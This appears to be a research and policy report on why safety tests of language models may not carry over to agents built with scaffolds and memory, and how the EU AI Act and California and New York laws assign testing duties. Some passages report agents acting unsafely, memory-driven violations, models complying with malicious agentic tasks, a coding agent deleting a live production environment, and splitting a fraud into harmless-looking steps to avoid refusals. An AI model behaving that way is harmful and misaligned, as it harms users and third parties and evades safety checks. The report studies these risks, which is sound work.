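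where C is the number of pairs of agents that the short test puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. The share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so the result of 0.80 for new scaffolds means 90%.

On GAIA, Ndzomga's short test ranked agents much as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. Both rankings cover the same agents, each with its own model and scaffold. The result therefore shows that a few tasks can stand in for many, but not that a model keeps its rank when someone moves it to another scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues tested that directly on results from the same leaderboard, and only about 58% of model pairs kept their order between the two GAIA scaffolds. Their result is the relevant one for predicting how agents will behave from tests of models.

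In an extreme case, the scaffold can completely hide the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set-up where the scaffold made the decisions that mattered and seven models submitted identical output. The scorer checked only the form of the answer, so made-up records scored as high as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and compared the answers with the truth, differences appeared, and the ranking by worst-case performance differed from the ranking by average performance. The worst-case ranking may be more useful for safety.

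### Safe answers inside a scaffold

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a safety test doesn't give a lower bound on how well an agent built on it will behave. An agent that behaves well in one scaffold may behave worse in another, and the people who deploy it will probably use a different scaffold from the one tested.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user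 to please them) and refusals. The refusal benchmark penalises both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when Gringras asked the models directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The odds of a safe answer were about 3.15 with direct questions and 3.02 in the ReAct loop, an odds ratio of 0.96. ReAct's 0.8-point drop is statistically significant but falls within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

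Larger effects partly cancel out in these averages. The critic raised truthfulness from 83.5% to 87.6%, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contains the answer. A follow-up experiment suggests this drop occurred because strong instructions to look for bias pushed models towards answering "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. Map-reduce lowered truthfulness to 64.2% but improved scores on the refusal benchmark. It made almost no difference to sycophancy on average, because Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

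Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The scaffold can still matter, because effects in opposite directions add little to this figure. A company using Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would care about the 16.8-point change, regardless of how Llama's score changed.

### The effect of answer format

Much of the damage from map-reduce seems to have come from changing the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, but when the model split a question up, it usually left out the answer options, so the calls that handled the parts had to answer open questions. Gringras recorded 423 of these calls and found signs of answer options in only eight. The last call received the original question with its options and had to turn the partial answers into a choice.

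To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every call for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for part of the improvement.

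The format of the questions affected scores even without map-reduce. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple choice and 53.3% of the time in open form. Bias and truthfulness scores were also about 5 or 6 points higher in open form, while scores on a general knowledge test were 9 points lower. The ranking of the models changed too, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 the least sycophantic in open form.

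These gaps reflect changes in both what the models wrote and how Gringras scored it, because software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key and another language model judged the open ones. Still, agents rarely work by answering multiple-choice questions. If a small change to a test can move a safety score by 20 points, the score is weak evidence about an agent that edits files and sends messages.

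### Refusals when the model can act

The small effect of ReAct in this experiment is reassuring only for agents that answer questions. The loop had a calculator, a tool for searching the prompt and a scratchpad, none of which could affect anything outside the test. Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed records used any of them.

Studies of agents with more consequential tools are less reassuring. Gringras cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found leading models surprisingly compliant with openly malicious tasks when run as agents. On *Agent-SafetyBench*, which has 2,000 test cases, none of 16 models scored above 60% for safety. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of the risky scenarios they set up in realistic agent deployments.

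A poor result for an agent doesn't prove that the scaffold stopped the model from refusing, since the model might have complied in a chat too. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whom Gringras also cites, provide more direct evidence on whether good behaviour in chat carries over to agents. They found that safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when models moved from chat to agentic tasks. So the same model can behave well in conversation and badly as an agent.

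A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them when it runs as an agent. One plausible reason is that much refusal training pairs a person's request with a written reply, while an agent may reach a harmful step after dozens of harmless ones and respond with a tool request. A scaffold can also hide the purpose of a task. If it divides a fraud into writing a polite letter, looking up an address and filling in a form, a model that sees only one of these steps has little reason to refuse.

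Gringras's result for map-reduce, where scores on the refusal benchmark went up, does not necessarily contradict this, because the model should answer three quarters of the requests in that benchmark. A scaffold that made a model refuse less often could raise the total score because the model would answer more harmless requests, even if it also answered more harmful ones. To find out whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it runs in an agent, developers need to give it the same harmful request in a chat and in the agent, and to report results for harmful and harmless requests separately.

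Scaffolds can also improve safety. Rosser and Foerster, also cited by Gringras, used an automated search to find arrangements of several agents that behaved more safely, and reported a 79.4% improvement. The model's own score is therefore an unreliable guide to an agent's safety, which can be better or worse than the score suggests.

### Why memory makes test results expire

Suppose a company tests its agent in January and deploys it with persistent memory. In the notation for agents, the January test measured

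π(a | X; θ, Σ₀)

and by July the company is running

π(a | X; θ, Σ₁₈₀)

The weights θ and the scaffold's prompts, tools and control logic are the same. But the memory m now contains six months of notes about customers, past decisions and ways of working, all of which can end up in the model's prompt.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses the term "evidence currency" for the assumption that a successful test remains good evidence until somebody formally changes the system. Engineers usually protect this assumption by freezing the system, numbering each version, and retesting after defined changes. An agent with persistent memory changes as it works, with no new version number to prompt another test.

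*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through many independent tasks involving records, memos, forms and emails. The experiments covered eight memory designs, as well as personal agents such as OpenClaw with built-in memory. Agents with memory consistently committed more safety violations than agents without it, and their violation rate tended to rise as they accumulated experience, an increase that a test of a new agent would have missed.

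Something as ordinary as saved notes can make an agent behave in ways that tests of its model don't predict. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save a user's claim and later read it back as trusted information. Suppose a manager wrongly tells an agent that refunds don't need approval. A chat test would show whether the model agrees with the manager at the time, but not that the agent saved the claim and used it weeks later to approve a refund for somebody else.

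How quickly a test result goes out of date depends on the agent's memory as well as the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested ten memory systems at intervals over 50 sessions and concluded that this kind of ageing comes from the interaction between an agent and the design of its memory. The model's developer therefore can't give one expiry date for test results that suits every agent. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), even benchmarks that let earlier experience influence later actions reset the agent's identity and the user's consent between tasks. They wouldn't catch an agent that treats last month's permission to read someone's email as still valid.

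Test results would become out of date for another reason if models kept learning after release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as it works. Users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less. The post treats this as a separate problem from memory and says continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Agents with persistent memory are already in use, and their test results can become out of date even though their weights never change.

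If every test run starts with an empty memory, repeating the tests doesn't show how an agent will behave once its memory has grown. Liu makes this point formally in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*. Two agents can behave identically in every situation the tests can produce, while one of them behaves dangerously in some situations that arise only after deployment. Repeating the tests can't distinguish between them. To conclude that a tested agent is safe, the evaluator must also assume something that connects the tested situations to the others, for example that behaviour changes only gradually as memory grows.

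Evaluators can narrow that gap by testing agents that already have a history. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes tracking how a system's behaviour changes from its starting profile, both across sessions and from turn to turn within a session. The proposal includes doing this in a sandbox before release. For example, a company could put its agent through six months of simulated work and test it at several points, though real customers will give it experiences that the simulation lacks.

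Researchers can also watch agents in a realistic setting with real people. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers put six agents on a live Discord server for two weeks, with email accounts, persistent files and unrestricted access to a command line. Twenty colleagues made ordinary requests or tried to find weaknesses. The test revealed ten vulnerabilities and six kinds of safe behaviour. An open-ended test like this can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it is hard to repeat exactly, and the findings apply to those six agents and the histories they built up.

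Even an agent without memory may change after its test if it runs on a rented model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from 13 companies that develop or host models. None published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system customers were using.

### Old models and missing settings in published tests

People who can't run their own tests rely on published ones, which are often about older models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared each model with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus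 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also be more careful than average in other ways, so the gap could be larger in the rest.

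Missing settings are a problem whichever figure is right. Of the papers on reasoning models that the audit could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. A paper might try a cheap model with no tools and conclude that AI can't diagnose a disease, and a reader might then assume the same about an agent that can search medical journals. Small handicaps can also add up. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a system's performance and act independently, together they leave

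0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

or 63% of it. In practice the settings interact, and Gringras and Salahshoor point out that being far from the frontier doesn't make a result wrong. They didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models. Their remedy is a 13-item checklist for authors, which covers such details as the exact model version, the date, the tools and the scaffold.

### Which results carry over

A model's knowledge seems to carry over fairly well to an agent built on it. As a control, Gringras tested the models on 500 factual questions about AI, and none of the three scaffolds significantly lowered their accuracy. If a plain test shows that a model can explain how to make something dangerous, an agent built on it can probably do so too, unless the scaffold blocks the answer. Demonstrated skills carry over similarly if the agent has equivalent tools and a large enough budget. A failed test is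 much weaker evidence about the agent, and so is the model's place in a ranking.

To learn whether an agent will refuse requests it should refuse, respect permissions and resist false information, testers need to test the assembled agent, with the tools it will have in use and a memory that contains more than a few clean notes. They need to repeat the test whenever the model, tools or instructions change, and also after a set period of use, because memory can change the agent's behaviour even when the other parts stay the same.

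The start-up with a bug-fixing agent can do this for its own product, though it depends on the developer to announce changes to the rented model. A developer that uses an agent internally is in the best position, since it can copy the agent's memory and test the copy. When an individual combines a downloaded model with a public scaffold, the combination may never be tested. The only formal evaluation may be the one the developer ran before publishing the weights, so its safety margin has to cover scaffolds and memories that didn't exist at the time.

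## How does the EU AI Act reach an agent?

The EU's AI Act determines who has to test an agent or the model it runs on. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive AI regulation to date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages until 2028. It covers companies anywhere that sell AI models or systems in the EU. It has no separate category for agents. One set of rules applies to the model inside an agent and another to the assembled product, so a company's duties depend on which of the two it provides.

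### Models and systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based" system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products.

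The EU AI Act's recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves. Under Recital 97, AI models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 97*). A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The rules for models continue to apply when the model is inside a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to one agent.

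The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause serious harm across the EU, and that this harm could spread through the products built on them. Their providers must also evaluate the models (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

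For AI systems, the Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. Most of the other duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include education, recruitment and the courts. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties.

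The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* holds that the two definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Future Society, a non-profit, used the same reasoning in a 2025 report. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about that report, Staes-Polet described agents as general-purpose models "with scaffolding added on top" and said the model rules and the high-risk rules can apply to them at the same time. Staes-Polet thought it an open question whether agents would qualify as high-risk, though many uses clearly could.

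### The compute thresholds and the one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out which models the rules cover. According to the Commission's summary, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is about the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it can fall outside the category if it is too narrow, and a versatile model below it can still qualify.

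The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can try to show that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

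The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and according to the Commission's page on agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive under point (e). *Recital 111* also mentions a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to".

Designation is the most direct way to account for a scaffold under the model rules. But tools are part of the scaffold, and the same model may have no tools in one product and fifty in another. The Commission would have to decide whether to count only the tools the developer supplies or also those other companies add. Either way, the model's provider would bear the duties, even if a start-up had written the scaffold that made the model worrying.

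The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Let C be the compute used to train the original and c the compute used to modify it. The company that makes the change becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if

c > C / 3

A company that changes an existing model enough to count as a model provider only has to document its own changes and any new training data, not the whole model. The Commission set this threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a model provider's duties.

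A modification to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would need more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, to count under a one-third rule. Much smaller modifications can still be useful. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Toolformer's training in tool use improved its arithmetic as much as increasing training compute more than twentyfold would have. That training would have needed about 330 times more compute to count under the rule.

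The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out, so a company that ignored them would be taking a risk.

### The start-up's agent

The start-up's bug-fixing agent runs on a rented model, so the start-up writes only the scaffold. That uses no training compute, so c = 0. Improving the scaffold never brings the start-up closer to the one-third threshold, and the model's developer remains its only provider. The inference compute customers use to run the agent doesn't count towards the threshold either.

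The start-up does provide an AI system, because it develops one and sells it under its own name. It therefore has a few duties whatever the agent is for. It must not sell a system that breaks one of the Act's bans, and it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also lists the Act's transparency rules among those that coding agents trigger. It adds that another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies if the agent's code goes into products with digital elements.

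Whether the start-up has the heavier duties depends on the agent's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The table applies Nannini and colleagues' classification to an agent that the start-up could sell for several purposes.

| Purpose | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in software | No |
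| Answering customers and issuing refunds | No, unless it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Screening and ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Assessing people's creditworthiness | Yes |

The model and much of the scaffold could be the same in every row. The classification doesn't depend on how well the agent works. If a new review loop raises the share of bugs the agent fixes from 20% to 70%, the start-up's duties stay the same, because neither the training compute nor the purpose has changed.

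This is harder to defend if the scaffold improves a dangerous ability. Finding a bug and finding a security flaw are similar skills, so a better scaffold might also make the agent much better at breaking into computers. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that only model providers have to address this kind of malicious use. The cybersecurity requirements for system providers mainly concern attacks on their own systems. The start-up may therefore have no duty under the Act to check whether its scaffold makes the agent a useful hacking tool, although the model's developer may have to consider that possibility.

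The EU has shown that it can regulate whole systems based on what they can do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems without adequate safeguards whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible. Since 2 December 2026, companies have had to consider what their assembled products can produce, whatever their stated purpose. No comparable rule exists for agents that could carry out cyberattacks.

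Whether an agent counts as high-risk may depend more on its versatility than on its skill. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

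This could affect the start-up if it gives the agent a browser and an email account and starts advertising it as a general office assistant. With those tools, the agent could plausibly be used for recruiting as well as programming. To stay outside the high-risk category, the start-up would need to define the agent's purpose narrowly and keep to that definition in its sales material, which would be difficult if it advertises the agent as able to do any office job.

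A customer might still use the bug-fixing agent to rank job applicants. If the customer changes the agent's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Article 25(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires the start-up, as the original provider, to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give the customer access for testing. The start-up can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system.

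Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company could therefore build a recruitment agent on a free and open-source scaffold and have no right to help from the scaffold's developers, even if the scaffold causes the agent to fail.

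### An individual with a downloaded model

The individual in the second case combines an open-weight model with a public scaffold and runs both at home. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activities from deployer duties, and the definition of a deployer also excludes them. A freelance programmer who runs the same agent for paying clients would be a deployer, though fixing bugs would still not be a high-risk use.

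It is less clear who provides the assembled agent. A provider develops a system and either sells it or puts it into service under their own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A person who connects a model to a scaffold at home might therefore technically be a provider. The personal-use exemption refers only to deployers' duties, but few provider duties would apply to an ordinary bug-fixing agent.

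The person who published the scaffold probably has even fewer duties. A scaffold with no model in it is not a general-purpose model, and it can't infer anything on its own, so it may not be an AI system either. If it did count as one, Article 2(12) would probably exempt it. This article exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules, according to the text of the amended Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

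The European Commission exempts the company that trained the model from most of the documentation duties if the company releases the model under a free licence, makes the parameters public and doesn't charge for it. The company still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the exemption doesn't apply, and the company must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

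The Act therefore treats a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP very differently from one trained with just over it. Unless the Commission designates the smaller model, its provider has no duty to test it for dangerous capabilities, with or without a scaffold. Someone could then give it a good scaffold and a large inference budget. The resulting agent might do more than the larger model does in a simple loop, and nobody in the supply chain would have had to check for that in advance.

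Fine-tuning the model at home wouldn't change this. If training the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the individual would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning to become a model provider. At an assumed but realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a top graphics processor would need about 80 years to do that. An individual can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computation.

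### An agent used only inside the company

In the third case, a developer internally uses an agent that runs on an unreleased model. The model rules apply once a provider places its model on the EU market, which suggests that they would not cover a model with no customers. Recital 97 allows an exemption for a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. A developer whose agents write most of the code for its commercial products might not meet the second condition.

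The exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models. According to Recital 97, models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same interpretation. On this reading, a developer that runs its internal agents on a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, even if the developer never sells access to it.

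The developer could make two arguments against this from the main text of the Act. The first relies on its exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception.

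A developer that is still testing its agent can probably rely on Article 2(8). That argument gets weaker once its engineers use the agent for their daily work, because the agent is then in service, though the text doesn't specify exactly where testing ends and use begins. If the daily work is AI research, the developer might still argue that the agent's work is itself research and development on a future model. The exclusion for scientific research looks harder to use, because few companies train a frontier model solely for science.

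The second argument is about geography. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market "in the Union". If a Californian company keeps a model on its own servers for staff in California, it is hard to see when it places the model on that market. The Act does cover foreign providers of AI systems if the output is used in the EU, and code written by the agent could end up in products sold there. But for a bug-fixing agent, only the light rules for systems would then apply. The duty to evaluate the model would still depend on whether the model itself counted as being on the EU market.

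Enforcement is also difficult when outsiders don't know the model exists. The Commission learns that a model has crossed the threshold mainly from the developer's notification. A developer that plans to release the model in Europe has good reason to notify early, since the duty can arise before training ends. One that plans never to release it might decide it has nothing to report.

### Testing models with scaffolds attached

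For models with systemic risk, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice closes part of the gap between model and agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 require companies that sign the Code to test models in ways that bring out their capabilities in practice, including with tools and scaffolds. Testing only single, self-contained requests would not be enough. The evaluations must also be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they didn't expect.

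The Code requires these companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use the lists in Appendix 1.3 to identify other systemic risks. These lists cover capabilities such as adaptive learning, and problems that arise when AI systems collude or fail to coordinate. The European Commission cites this appendix as one of the places where the Code covers autonomy and the use of models in agents.

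The assessment results determine whether the company may release the model. The company compares them with risk levels it defined in advance, adding a safety margin for future gains in capability and for the limits of its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards can include access controls and protections specifically for agents. Outside evaluators take part, and monitoring continues after release.

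These provisions would considerably improve the start-up case. The developer of the rented model would have tested it in an agent loop before release and looked for the hacking abilities that the start-up has no duty to check for. The developer could also monitor requests sent to its servers. For the individual with a downloaded model, the test before release matters more, because the developer can't see how the model is used afterwards.

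How much protection this gives depends on what the developer can foresee. A developer can easily foresee and run a public loop of 100 lines, but it is much harder to anticipate a scaffold that a start-up keeps secret and improves every week, especially if it includes a customer's private data. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to explain exactly what providers must do to assess "foreseeable" integration into agents. They also find no guidance on who should reduce risks that arise only when several agents interact.

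Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity, which would place the burden of proof on the regulator. Under recital 41 of the Omnibus, however, the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that tests its model in a weak scaffold therefore can't assume that signing the Code will protect it.

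### Supervision and dates

The AI Office has always had sole responsibility for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made it the only supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems provided by the police or banks. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that this supervisory role began on 2 August 2026.

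Two nearly identical agents can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises Claude Code, which Anthropic makes and runs on its own models. If a start-up builds a coding agent on the same Claude model, a national authority supervises the agent, while the AI Office supervises the model. If that agent does something dangerous, the national authority may need to know how Anthropic tested the model. It can ask the AI Office to request this information, but it then depends on both the AI Office and Anthropic to explain the failure.

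When the AI Office investigates a system it supervises, it can order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and keep data. It can also enter business premises, impose fines, and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate. These powers would suit an investigation of an agent, because the evidence may be in the scaffold's logs and memory files as well as the model.

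Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects to hold more, and plans to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

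| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties; transparency rules; the AI Office's powers over systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
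| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, even a start-up that sells an agent for ranking job applicants has almost a year before it must meet the high-risk requirements. The amended duties to cooperate under Article 25 are in the same chapter and have the same delay. For now, the duties of model providers are the main protection against an agent's dangerous capabilities.

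### Are the existing definitions enough?

Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission that the Act covers agents. They find that an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition's "varying levels of autonomy" cover both an agent that asks permission for each step and one that never asks. In their view, "adaptiveness after deployment" includes an agent that accumulates memories. They think lawmakers deliberately created no special category for agents, so that the definition wouldn't need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

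Most agents are language models that call tools in a loop, so Nannini and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell from an agent's design which rules should apply. They recommend that providers start instead by listing everything the agent does to the outside world, the data and systems it connects to, and the people it affects. A recruitment agent would then face strict rules because it can keep someone from getting a job, even if its model is small and the software around it is simple.

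Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies but doubt that its duties suit agents. They object to what they call artifact-centric governance, or rules built around a distinct model or system. The Act assumes that a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends, that its risks stay fairly stable after release, and that each company in the chain has a clear role. An agent may pick up new tools, remember what users tell it and pass work to other companies' agents. Many of its risks therefore come from the setting it works in, which neither the model's provider nor the system's provider could fully examine beforehand.

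Some individual requirements also fit agents badly. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, which makes sense for software that reads X-rays. But Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to measure its accuracy against. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but Gardhouse and Oueslati note that stopping an agent doesn't undo an order it has placed or a payment it has made.

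The high-risk rules don't apply to many agents, including the start-up's, so how well these requirements fit agents makes no difference in those cases. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. An agent sold for programming is not normally high-risk, so better accuracy or oversight rules for high-risk systems wouldn't have covered Kiro. Even if the Commission is right that the definitions include such agents, their providers may still have few duties.

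Memory also complicates the assessment of high-risk agents. Their providers must show before release that the system meets the requirements, and a later "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider can plan for an agent to save notes, but it is much harder to plan for everything the agent might do after six months of saving them.

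Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. Properly enforced, the Act would therefore keep such agents out of recruitment and credit decisions until their providers could trace the changes. Providers could start by keeping a history of the agent's memory. Technical standards might specify how much tracing is enough, but most of the drafts weren't public when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

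The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists guidelines up to July 2026 on prohibited practices, definitions, general-purpose models, high-risk systems and transparency, but none specifically on agents. The Commission has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security. The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining them, and only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

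The Omnibus may also have made drift harder to deal with. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, those rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could release a recruitment agent with persistent memory in November 2027 and never change its code. By 2029, the agent might treat applicants quite differently because of what it had stored, and the company could argue that its design had never changed.

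## What do American state laws and company safety policies cover?

The EU places some duties on whoever provides an assembled agent, but California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI place duties only on companies that train very large models. A start-up that builds an agent on a rented model has no duties under either state law, however capable the agent is. The model developer's duties regarding such agents depend largely on a safety policy that the developer writes itself.

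### Who has duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definitions almost word for word. Its current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

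In both laws, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, including affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. Their duties differ:

- Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.
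- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

Under the California and New York laws, a smaller company that trains a frontier model has some duties, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking them. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

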